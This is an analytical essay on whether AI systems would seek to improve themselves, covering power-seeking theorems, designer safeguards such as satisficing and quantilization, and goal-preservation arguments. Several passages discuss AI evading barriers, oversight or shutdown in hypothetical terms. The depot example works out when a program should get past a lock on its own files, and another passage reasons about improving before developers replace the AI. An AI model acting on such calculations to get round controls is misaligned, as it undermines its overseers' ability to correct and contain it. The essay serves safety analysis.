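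The theorem can apply to rules that don't maximise anything. One rule in the paper reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends the player to the ghost only if the number is 1. A rule that heads for the ghost whatever its setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Another of the paper's examples picks an outcome at random. The theorem covers this rule even though it has no reason to do anything, so the theorem describes how settings and behaviour are related but doesn't by itself establish an incentive.

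The result also depends on whether we count rules that score moves or rules that score their consequences. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose the player will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. Four of the five moves avoid the ladder, so most rules that score moves for their own sake will get the player killed. Most rules that score later consequences will choose the ladder, because most of what the player could do later requires surviving. An agent trained to prefer particular actions might likewise have no general tendency to acquire capability. Turner and Tadepalli consider such agents less worrying but also less useful.

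Capability is a precondition in their argument. Suppose an algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first and find a sword there. If it gets more reward for the key in the first room than for the sword, it stays; if we swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword. An older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no such change to its rewards can send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so produce stronger tendencies to seek power. If so, more capable systems would seek more power, but this wouldn't show that systems seek to become more capable.

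### Agents that gather resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an agent a fixed goal, instead of counting goals, and work out how its best strategy would treat parts of the world that the goal ignores. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources it puts in a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it always finds the strategy that maximizes this sum.

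An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility for it. The agent then has no reason to protect or damage the region for its own sake, and the region matters to it only as a source of resources. In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. If people living in a region fought back, the model could therefore represent the harm to the agent's plans elsewhere only as lost resources.

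The theorems rely on a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that produces new resources and eventually replaces any it used, as solar panels do when they generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose an agent can achieve 100 units of utility elsewhere without resources from a certain meadow, and 130 if it collects the meadow's energy. If the agent is indifferent to the meadow and collecting the energy is a cheap lunch, every optimal strategy takes resources from the meadow. The result also holds if the agent cares slightly about the meadow. If the meadow's best and worst states differ by 20 units for the agent, it still takes the resources, because 130 is more than 100 + 20. If they differ by 40, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

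In a toy version, each region is a row of bits, and the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It gains a unit of energy when it permanently burns out a bit and uses a unit when it flips one. As long as the other regions start with enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in a region the agent doesn't care about. An agent that does care about the region still changes it, turning the bits into 1s or burning them until at most one 0 is left.

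These theorems are about resources, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a crude way to include some kinds of self-improvement. The agent could at first be able to act only once every hundred steps, and more often after it acquired computing power. If it could get the computing power without any lasting loss, and if acting more often let it achieve a better result than any it could achieve otherwise, every optimal strategy would include the upgrade. The theorem can't be evidence for the lasting-benefit and net-gain premises of the informal argument, because it assumes them as these two conditions.

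The model can't represent a gain in intelligence, because its agent already finds the best strategy. The authors call their workarounds "somewhat ad hoc" and leave modeling agents with limited reasoning to future research. They suggest such a model might reveal incentives to acquire computing power and become more rational, which would be much closer to what Omohundro had in mind.

### Desires drawn at random

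An agent may pass up a useful improvement because it takes too much time, as the agent with 100 days did when it declined its third course. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies what agents would pursue by imagining a perfectly rational superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each possible outcome a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers all have the same expected value, are as likely to fall above it as below it, and are independent of one another. In a single choice between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Its preferences become predictable only when there are more than two acts or when one choice leads to another, and in those cases Gallow finds three biases.

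*Leaving less to chance.* An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the random numbers assigned to its possible outcomes. If only one outcome is possible, the average is just that outcome's number, which may be very high or very low. If many are possible, high and low numbers tend to cancel out. Gallow shows that, when the numbers are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. An act with four equally likely outcomes therefore has half the spread of an act with one certain outcome. Among three or more acts, the best usually has an unusually high expected utility, so acts with more certain outcomes are more often the best. The bias can be slight. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being best.

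*Preserving desires.* Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

*Keeping choices open.* Suppose an agent with random desires can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for five days. The first prize is the best only one time in five, so the agent usually waits, as in the robot's fork. Gallow points out that a preference for further choices isn't a preference for survival. If an agent could either play Russian roulette, with another choice after every round it survived, or take a safe option that ended the game, random desires could favour playing because it allows more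 choices later.

Gallow finds no bias towards self-improvement. He argues that an agent that enhanced its own mind would, if anything, leave more to chance, because it couldn't foresee what choices it would make afterwards. He thinks this is some reason to expect less self-improvement, to the extent that the results are unpredictable.

That conclusion applies his theorem about chance to self-improvement, and it depends on how well the agent can predict an upgrade's effects. The bias towards keeping choices open would favour an upgrade that reliably gave the agent more options, while the bias against chance would count against one with unpredictable effects. Many real upgrades would have both features, and we can't tell from random desires alone which would matter more.

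### How much the theorems support

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorems don't establish the strongest claim.

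Part of his case is that the theorems don't establish the conclusion. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They acknowledge that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. This limitation matters less for self-improvement, because an agent could have a reason to become more capable without wanting to rule the world.

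Another objection affects both arguments. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. It would follow, implausibly, that engineers could make AI systems harmless by giving them access to Dreamland. A defender could reply that the states in Dreamland are so alike that a sensible agent would value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states, which the original result depends on.

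The same change reverses the result for self-improvement. If we replace the one room on the left of the robot's fork with ten, and draw every reward independently, the probability that the robot should go right falls from 3/4 to 3/13. If the ten rooms always had equal rewards, it would be 3/4 again, and if the three rooms on the right also had equal rewards, it would be 1/2. The result depends on which differences between outcomes matter to the agent's goal, and the theorem doesn't determine those.

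Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, whereas the theorems are about rearrangements of that goal. If an agent values being shut down more than anything else, it will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it do something else. Turner and colleagues' result is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know an agent's goal and has no reason to think one arrangement of its values is more likely than another.

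With trained systems we do have such reasons, because developers choose what to reward. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and so show at most that designers need some judgement. Turner and colleagues accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this difficulty needs a separate argument. Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial link between the theorems and training. They suggest that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent, so rearranging the rewards would rearrange its goals. They call this speculation and note that a trained agent need not adopt its reward as its goal.

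The objection about training applies equally to the sceptical results. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that what matters is whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. They apply this point to Gallow too, because he draws desires at random. If random goals are a poor guide to trained ones, neither his failure to find a bias towards self-improvement nor the robot's three-in-four figure is a prediction about real systems.

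Training could make an AI system more or less likely to have goals that favour greater capability. Companies train AI systems for long, difficult work such as writing software, and goals suited to that work may favour greater capability more often than random goals would. Training a system to finish each small job quickly and then stop could have the opposite effect.

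## Whether designers' expectations and limits remove the incentive

Suppose the company that sold the depot its planning program expects the program to stay at about 900 parcels a day. The manual gives that figure, and nobody at the company has ever seen the program change its own files. The program uses none of this in its calculation. With thirty days left, rewriting those files would still gain 560 more parcels on average than improving tomorrow's routes. The company could alter that comparison by changing the program's goal, the odds of success, the number of days or what the program can do, but not by expecting a certain level of performance.

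The designers' expectation may still be correct. Programmers who know that their program only compares routes with other routes can safely predict that it won't rewrite itself. Designers have less basis for such a prediction when a system learned its behaviour in training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on when AI systems would seek power, points out that the conditions for power-seeking can arise even if the designers neither intend nor expect them. Training a model only to predict the next word could in principle make it able to plan. A model that learns to be harmless might end up trying to minimise harm in the distant future as well as in the present conversation. It would then have a very long-term goal that nobody meant to give it, and a long period in which greater capability could help it achieve that goal.

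### Barriers to self-modification

Designers can also forbid a system to change itself, but Omohundro doubts that this would work on a powerful system. He argues that if a change would serve the system's goal, the system will treat any barrier to it as another problem to solve. In his 2008 paper, he considers a system whose operating software prevents it from altering its own code. The system could look for a way to alter that software, or persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. He expects an arms race as the designers respond with stronger barriers.

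Designers could instead build the system to avoid changing itself, for instance by giving it a revulsion to editing its own code. Omohundro thinks this would be easy to do for any specific kind of change, but the system could then get the same benefit in another way. It could build a helper to carry out the improved computation, or add a new layer of software on top of its own and improve only that layer. A depot program built not to edit its route-finder might write a separate program that finds better routes and give those routes to the drivers, leaving its own code unchanged.

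This argument shows that improvement would still benefit a system that faces a barrier. It doesn't show that the system will try to get past the barrier, because trying has downsides and may fail. Carlsmith complains that writers on AI risk often skip this step. In his framework, an AI compares its best way of breaking the rules with its best way of keeping them. The comparison depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much it values what it would gain, how much it objects to the actions required, how bad failure would be, and how content it would be keeping to the rules.

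Suppose the depot's program has to get past a lock on its files before it can rewrite anything. If it fails, the manager notices and replaces it with an older program that gets only 800 parcels a day delivered on time. Over thirty days,

- polishing tomorrow's routes yields 27,020 parcels;
- getting past the lock and attempting the rewrite yields an expected 27,580;
- getting caught yields 900 on the first day and 800 on each of the other 29, or 24,100.

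The attempt is worthwhile only if the program has more than an 84% chance of getting past the lock. A program that estimates its chance at 70% would still benefit from a better route-finder, but it should not try to get past the lock. A longer period would hardly change the threshold, because the program would also lose more by failing.

However, a more capable program would have a better chance of getting past the lock, so it would be less deterred by it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI could almost ignore the risk of failure and could probably find a route that avoided any steps it objected to. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for systems far more capable than the people guarding them. For weaker systems, a barrier with a serious penalty for failure may be enough to deter them.

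Barriers also reduce what a system can do for its owners. A program that couldn't affect anything outside its computer would be easy to contain, but it couldn't plan the depot's routes. Designers who want a system to write software have to let it create programs, and some of those programs could be helpers of the kind Omohundro describes.

### Heavily optimised by others or by itself

Yudkowsky has an argument that doesn't depend on whether a particular barrier would hold. Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, consider agents powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives. They give two reasons to expect that strong, general optimisation will have shaped any such agent:

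- The practical ways of building an agent that powerful already involve a great deal of optimisation.
- An agent that reached that level without it would go on to optimise itself.

The conclusion follows if either claim is true, so someone who rejects it has to show that both are false. Yudkowsky and Bagiński think stopping a powerful agent from optimising itself would be harder than building one without heavy optimisation.

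They allow one kind of exception, in which developers might run algorithms that people already understand on an enormous amount of computing power and somehow prevent the resulting AI from modifying itself or building helpers. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines such an AI running on Google's or Amazon's computers and capable enough to design nanotechnology. People would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve.

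Developers who prevent an AI from improving itself would give up whatever capability it could have gained that way, and nobody knows how much that would be. A well-funded and careful project might still be the first to build a very powerful AI if the loss were small, but a less careful project could overtake it if the loss were large.

Deciding not to build a self-improving system also doesn't guarantee the exception. The Arbital page compares an AI that wasn't built to improve itself to people, who can't rewrite their brains but invented calculators because they found arithmetic hard. An AI that thought very differently from how it would prefer to think might build similar aids for itself, and its supervisors might not notice every one. The exception is therefore most likely to hold for an AI that has little to gain from thinking differently.

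A commenter on the same page questions whether the exception describes anything distinctive. Researchers already use powerful software to develop AI, and the commenter expects such tools to improve until human involvement no longer helps. On this view, "self-modification" is just AI systems designing AI systems, and banning it means choosing inefficient methods and persuading everyone else to do the same. The commenter thinks that would work only if the world became convinced that the danger was dire. A respondent accepts that ordinary neural-network training could be called self-improvement, but says it doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding what is going on. The respondent's distinction therefore depends on whether people can follow the changes, regardless of who or what makes them.

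AI development so far has been closer to what the commenter describes. Anthropic doesn't bar Claude from the work of improving AI, because it wants Claude's help.

Yudkowsky's either-or argument is also weaker evidence that agents will improve themselves than it may seem, because its conclusion would still be true if developers had done all the optimising and the agent had never sought to improve. Only the second claim concerns the agent's own incentive, and it seems to rest on the argument that improvement serves almost any goal, as a reader at Arbital suggests. Any reason to doubt that argument for a certain kind of agent is therefore also a reason to doubt the second claim for that agent.

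### What the incentive requires of a system

Carlsmith sorts the conditions for power-seeking into three sets, and with small changes they also apply to self-improvement.

- *Agency.* The system compares plans by some criteria, acts on the plan it chooses and carries it through. Its search has to include plans for improving itself.
- *Motivation.* At least part of what it wants concerns the outcomes of its actions, far enough ahead for an improvement to pay off.
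- *Incentive.* Taking everything it cares about into account, improving itself is better than its best alternative.

He expects most of the agency and motivation conditions to be met by default in the AI agents that companies are trying to build. An AI that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a company has to make plans, stick to them and care about results. He is much less sure that the incentive condition will be met, even for a superintelligence.

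Designers can try to break any of these conditions. To target motivation, they can give the system a short horizon or make it indifferent to later consequences. To change the incentive, they can bound its goal or penalize effort. Satisficing and quantilization mainly affect agency, because they change how the system chooses among the plans it has evaluated. A designer needs only one of the conditions to fail reliably, but each method makes the system less useful in a different way.

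### Short horizons and indifference to later consequences

An agent has a short horizon if it cares only about outcomes in the near future. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers might help it in principle, but it might not have time to hack into them and then use them.

How short a horizon must be to remove the incentive depends on how quickly an improvement makes up for the time spent on it. Suppose the depot's program has eight hours to plan tomorrow's routes, and its goal covers nothing after tomorrow. A rewrite that took all night would be useless. But a ten-minute rewrite that doubled its planning speed would leave seven hours and fifty minutes, enough to do more than fifteen hours' worth of planning at the old speed. Any rewrite that doubles its speed is worth making if it takes less than four hours. As systems get faster at improving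 themselves, a horizon that used to remove the incentive may no longer do so.

The improvements could also build up even if the program never planned beyond the next day. If the depot kept each night's changes, the next night's program would start from a better version and might improve it again. The depot could prevent this by restoring the original program every morning, but doing so would also discard the better route-finder.

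*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "myopic" training, in which developers ignore outcomes beyond a set time limit when they adjust the system, so training doesn't reward it for elaborate long-term plans. Developers can partly make up for the missing foresight by having an overseer approve or disapprove of individual steps. The paper cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this combination kept language-model agents from finding multi-step ways to score well without doing the task properly. One test case was a programming task in which the agent writes the tests before the code.

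Training of this kind removes one source of long-term goals, but a model could still acquire such a goal by accident, as in Carlsmith's example of harmlessness. The incentive depends on the time horizon of the goal the system ends up with.

A short horizon rules out some valuable work. Carlsmith mentions helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. But he thinks many tasks people want AI to do have fairly short horizons, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the unlimited future. Searching code for hidden vulnerabilities, or judging whether another AI's proposed action looks suspicious, doesn't seem to need a long horizon.

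Indifference to later consequences is a stronger restriction. An agent with this restriction ranks actions only by features of the actions themselves. Suppose the depot's program built each route by always sending the van to the nearest address it hadn't yet visited. It would have no reason to rewrite itself, tonight or in ten years' time, because none of its choices depend on how many parcels arrive. But always going to the nearest address can leave the van with a long drive back to the stops it skipped. A program that looks ahead would find better routes, so the depot would want one.

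### Bounded goals and the cost of effort

A bounded goal is one whose utility can't exceed some limit. Soares illustrates why such a limit isn't enough to remove the incentive with an example from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom gets no credit for extra buckets, but it maximises expected utility, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full. Like Bostrom's AI that recounts its 32 paperclips, it can almost always raise that probability a little further.

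Suppose the broom is 99.9% certain that the cauldron is full. The remaining risk is 0.001, perhaps because of a leak. If each check halves the remaining risk, the first adds 0.0005 to the broom's expected utility, the second adds 0.00025, and the third adds 0.000125. All the checks together can't add more than 0.001, but each one adds something, so a broom with free time and resources keeps checking. It would also have a reason to get better at checking, since that would bring it closer to certainty in the time it has.

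If each check lowers the broom's utility by 0.001 and the next check would gain it only 0.0005, the broom stops. A system that counts effort against its utility in this way is still a maximiser. It stops because stopping now has the highest expected utility, which is also why an agent with a deadline turns down a course that takes too long.

The result depends heavily on the size of the cost. The table shows what happens if the broom starts only 50% certain and each check halves the remaining risk.

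| Cost per check | Checks before the broom stops | Certainty when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.001 | 8 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 87.5% |

With a high penalty, the broom stops checking early, but Mickey is left with a one in eight chance of an empty cauldron. Lowering the penalty makes the broom more reliable, but it also does more things he didn't ask for.

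A penalty on effort can also leave an incentive for self-improvement at the start of a job, though the incentive disappears as the job nears completion. Suppose each check carries a penalty of 0.001, and the broom could first upgrade itself so that a check removed 90% of the remaining risk instead of half. Starting from 50% certainty, it would need three checks instead of eight and would end up more certain. The upgrade would be worthwhile if its penalty were less than about 0.0065, or roughly that of six checks. Once the broom was 99.9% certain, the upgrade would be worth nothing, because even a better check would add less than its penalty.

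*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* develops the idea for an agent that has to accomplish a task while using computing power efficiently. Searching for a better plan uses computing power too, so the agent should stop once the likely improvement no longer justifies the computing power needed to find it. It could be a perfect maximiser by its own standards and still search only moderately hard.

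However, a broom that cares only about the cauldron will ignore any water it uses up, buckets it wears out or sleep Mickey loses, unless Mickey includes them in its goal. He also has to decide how many units of utility to subtract for each check, and if he wants very reliable results, he will be tempted to choose a low number.

He then has to decide whose effort to penalize. Suppose the broom loses 0.001 units of utility for each check it makes, but nothing for checks made by other brooms. Starting from 50% certainty, it would lose about 0.01 units by doing the job itself, counting both the eight checks and the remaining risk. If building a helper lost it only 0.004 units, it would do better to build one and let it check forever without penalty. Even at 99.9% certainty, when the broom would make no more checks itself, it would still build a helper if doing so lost it only 0.0005 units, and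 the checking would continue.

A broader penalty would cover everything done on the broom's behalf by helpers, copies of itself and people it had persuaded to assist. That requires a way to tell which activity in the world results from the broom's actions. A penalty on energy use would be harder to avoid than one on the broom's own computation, because every helper needs energy. This holds only if the broom couldn't find an energy supply that the penalty didn't cover.

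### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose level is nine. Once it assigns a 90% probability to having made ten paperclips, it has reached that level and, unlike a maximiser, has no need to make more or keep counting them.

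The satisficer does have a reason to improve while it is below its level. If a satisficing broom requires 99% certainty and its present methods can reach only 95%, it needs better methods before it can stop. Designers who want to remove the incentive therefore have to set a level that the system can already reach in every situation where they use it.

Once its plan is good enough, a satisficer has no reason to improve, but also no reason not to. Suppose the broom could reach 99% certainty either by making seven checks or by building a tireless helper that maximises the probability of a full cauldron. Both plans are good enough, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't settle which it will choose. If the broom takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the outcome depends on its search order. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about lazy AIs. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes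 satisficing as "reflectively consistent", meaning that a satisficer will accept a plan to build another satisficer, but not "reflectively stable", because it may just as readily accept a plan to build a maximiser.

Armstrong's title makes the stronger claim that satisficers *want* to become maximisers. A reader replied that a satisficer stops when the loss from a little more effort would equal the gain, and so wouldn't become a maximiser because it can predict the loss. This is true of the broom that is penalised for its checks. But the reply changes the definition, since Armstrong's satisficer stops at a fixed level of expected utility and doesn't weigh losses against gains. The two designs also fail differently. The broom that is penalised for effort builds a helper when the penalty doesn't cover helpers, while the satisficer may build one for no particular reason.

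Satisficing gives up every benefit above the chosen level. If the depot's program accepted any plan expected to deliver 900 parcels on time, it might stop at the first one it found and miss another that would deliver 980. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* explores a more radical change, in which the agent aims at a target and has no utility function to maximise. Such an agent would have no standard by which more is always better, but its designers would still have to specify how it chooses among the many ways of hitting the target.

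### Quantilization

Quantilization deals with that choice by keeping the system close to a trusted pattern of behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designers start with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks at random from those, in proportion to their original probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the best 10%. If q is 1, the system imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it acts increasingly like a maximiser restricted to actions that the distribution includes.

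*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But someone who searches as hard as possible for the "best" apple by a faulty standard might choose only among bad ones.

A quantilizer's safety guarantee holds because it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If a human planner would build a maximising helper one time in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer builds one at most one time in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most one time in 100. The expected harm from using these systems is at most ten and a hundred times, respectively, the expected harm from following the distribution itself. A satisficer has no comparable protection, because it accepts a bizarre plan as readily as an ordinary one if both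 are good enough.

The guarantee covers unusual kinds of self-improvement but not ordinary ones, such as the tool upgrades that human programmers often make. Suppose 5% of the plans in the depot's trusted distribution include a better route-finder, and all of them rank in the top 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer would then upgrade the route-finder half the time. Quantilization therefore makes the system improve itself in roughly the ways people would, but more often. Designers who wanted no self-improvement would have to leave such plans out of the distribution.

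Repeated use weakens the protection. A one in 1,000 chance of building a maximising helper may be acceptable for one decision, but over 1,000 independent decisions it becomes a 63% chance of building at least one. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The protection also depends on how the designers specify the distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

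Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. Each system saw human demonstrations and received a score that only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards. Systems trained purely to maximise the score exploited the mismatch in all three tasks, and the robot leaned over until it fell. The quantilizers did better than these maximisers in every task. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. None of the systems could modify itself, so the results concern exploitation of a faulty score, not the incentive to improve.

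The limit that makes a quantilizer safer also restricts how much it can achieve. If people would think of a brilliant plan only one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most one time in 10,000, and it can never choose a plan that the trusted distribution leaves out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that the general strategy of making agents optimise less strongly would have a "significant performance cost", because it weakens all of an agent's planning, not only the dangerous parts. The paper says it is doubtful that the method would be worth this loss.

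## Whether an AI would refuse to improve for fear of changing its goals

An AI might decline to improve itself even if its designers placed no limits on it. Omohundro's argument for a drive to self-improvement assumes that the improved system will still pursue the same goal. Salib, a law professor whose paper Lawfare published in May 2024, thinks a capable AI would have good reason to doubt that assumption. He argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to, and that progress might therefore level off near human ability for a time.

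### Why an improved AI could be a rival

To align an AI is to make it pursue the goals its builder wants it to pursue. Researchers who expect this to be hard usually argue that great capability can go with almost any goal, and that a capable system with the wrong goal will tend to gather resources and protect itself. Salib accepts this and points out that it doesn't depend on who the builder is. If people have reason to fear an AI more capable than themselves, so does an AI that is thinking of building one. (He says the word "fear" can be a metaphor here, since the AI only has to act as if it were afraid.)

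Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new AI may start to dismantle the computers its maker runs on for their steel, and it will resist being switched off because it couldn't collect steel afterwards. Giving it the same goal as its maker may not help. If the first AI's goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself, an AI with a copy of that goal will count only its own paperclips. The two will compete for the same metal, and the more capable second AI will be better at getting it.

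This rivalry would disappear if both AIs valued every paperclip, no matter who made it. Salib doubts that many AIs would have such a goal. A system learns little from a reward it gets whenever anyone in the world makes a paperclip, so developers reward it for its own output, and it will probably learn goals that refer to itself.

The first AI could try to avoid the problem by sharing its objective function, the formula that scored it in training. It could use the same code to train the second AI, or to retrain itself and so become the second. Salib thinks this would still be risky, because a trained system may not pursue its objective function. It may have learned a different goal that happened to go with high scores, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. He cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests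 than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, though half were useless.

An AI trained to make paperclips by bending wire might come to value bending metal. If it retrained itself, the new version might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting instead. The new version would score higher on the objective function, but the original AI would regard the change as a disaster. The original AI also couldn't copy its real goal into the new version, because nobody yet knows how to find such a goal among a model's billions of parameters.

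Salib expects misgeneralization to be the normal result of training. An AI could earn the same rewards by pursuing many goals other than the intended one, so its first successes are likely to reinforce one of those. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones, which may be why people want food more than they want descendants. And developers discard systems that tamper with their own rewards, which removes some of those that pursue their objective function directly.

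These are good reasons to think that retraining could change an AI's goal, but weaker evidence that an AI would find alignment as hard as people do. Developers have to put a goal into a system that doesn't have it, whereas an AI that retrains itself starts with a system that does. It could make small changes to copies of itself and watch how they behave. Some risk would remain, because a copy whose goal had changed might behave well only until the test ended. Even so, the AI might have a better chance of success than its developers did.

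### Gans's economic model

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already used an economic model to argue that an AI would hold back from some kinds of self-improvement. In this "jungle" economy, stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. A paperclip AI starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in strength lets it seize more than it spent on the increase, it keeps going until it is stronger than everyone and can take everything, as in the familiar story of a paperclip AI that ruins the world.

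Gans then assumes instead that the AI can improve only by switching on separate specialist AIs with goals of their own, and that gaining strength takes a specialist in gaining power. In his terms, a control problem arises when a specialist's interests differ from its maker's, it wants more resources than its maker and all weaker agents hold, and it is stronger than its maker. A power specialist meets all three conditions. It would take everyone's metal, including the paperclip AI's, so the paperclip AI would make nothing. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the power specialist switched off.

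It does switch on research specialists, such as one that looks for ways to make paperclips from a wider range of materials. These cannot seize anything, so their maker can withhold resources from them. A research specialist won't switch on a power specialist either, because doing so would lose it its own resources.

In this model, the AI stays weak but keeps getting better at making paperclips. Gans's result concerns power over others and gives no reason to expect capability in general to level off. In that respect, it is nearly the opposite of Salib's prediction.

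Salib calls two of the model's assumptions strong, namely that an AI can improve only by creating narrower specialists and that it can't align them. On alignment, Gans argues that the paperclip AI could give a power specialist the goal of fetching resources for it, but the specialist could never be certain that it had finished or that it wouldn't need more power later. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so the specialist would keep gathering power, using metal that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. Gans leaves open whether an AI could change itself and remain committed to its original goal. If it could, the argument for restraint would fail and the paperclip AI would again seek all the power it could get.

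The VoxEU column *AI and the paperclip problem*, which presents the model to a wider audience, concedes that the optimistic result could fail if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves or can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". An AI that maximises expected utility would need much less than perfect confidence to decide to improve itself.

### How likely the goal must be to survive

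Suppose an AI would achieve 100 units of its goal by staying as it is. By improving, it would achieve 300 units if its goal survives and 0 if its goal changes. Improving therefore has the higher expected result whenever the goal has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving. Even if the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it will lose its goal, it should improve, because it can expect 0.4 × 300 = 120 units on average.

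More generally, the threshold is the value of staying divided by the value of improving with the goal intact.

| Value of staying | Value of improving, goal intact | Goal must survive with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 33% |
| 100 | 110 | 91% |
| 20 | 300 | 7% |

An AI that could rise only from 100 to 110 should refuse unless it is very confident that its goal would survive. In the last row, rivals would cut the value of staying the same to 20, so the AI has little to protect and should accept a 90% chance of losing its goal. Salib expects people to stop running old models once they have better ones, so an AI that refuses to improve may have much less than 100 to lose.

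*AI and the paperclip problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Gans's column, contains a more extreme version of this reply. If an AI values each additional paperclip equally, and improvement could let it make astronomically many, it should improve if it sees any chance of success. For example, if it could make a million paperclips in a factory or a trillion trillion after improving, one chance in a million trillion would be enough. The reply also contrasts the AI with people who think they may have solved alignment. They can wait for others with similar values to check or finish the work, but a paperclip AI knows that nobody else will build a paperclip maximiser if it doesn't.

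The extreme conclusion depends on the AI valuing every paperclip equally. If its utility were the square root of the number of units, the threshold in the first row would rise from 33% to 58%. If it had no use for more than 120 units, the threshold would be 83%. Salib's argument therefore applies more to AIs with more modest goals.

The calculation also assumes that a changed goal is worth nothing to the original AI. Gans's model makes the same assumption, because a power specialist leaves its maker with no paperclips. But an AI that came to prefer casting might still bend some metal, or keep some of its other earlier goals. If the changed AI still achieved 60 units by the old standard, the original would need only a 17% chance of its goal surviving intact for the improvement to be worthwhile.

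An AI that passes the threshold may still do better to wait. Suppose it would achieve 300 units if it improved now and its goal survived, but the chance of survival is only 40%, for an expected 120 units. Working on alignment first could raise that chance to 90% while reducing the eventual achievement by a tenth, to 270 units. Waiting would then be worth an expected 243 units. This supports the kind of pause Salib predicts, provided the AI expects to be around to benefit from it. If there were a 60% chance that its developers would replace it in the meantime and leave it with nothing, waiting would be worth only 97 units, and it should improve at once.

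Risks also accumulate over a series of improvements. If the goal has a 95% chance of surviving each step, it has only a 60% chance of surviving ten. The AI should therefore take a step only if it raises output by more than about 5.3%. Suppose it starts with an output of 100 units, and the available steps raise output by 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.1%. The AI would take the first four, for an expected output of 183 units, and decline the fifth, which would lower the expected output to 179. The risk to its goal would make it stop there even if the improvements took no time or resources.

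### Changes that need not touch the goal

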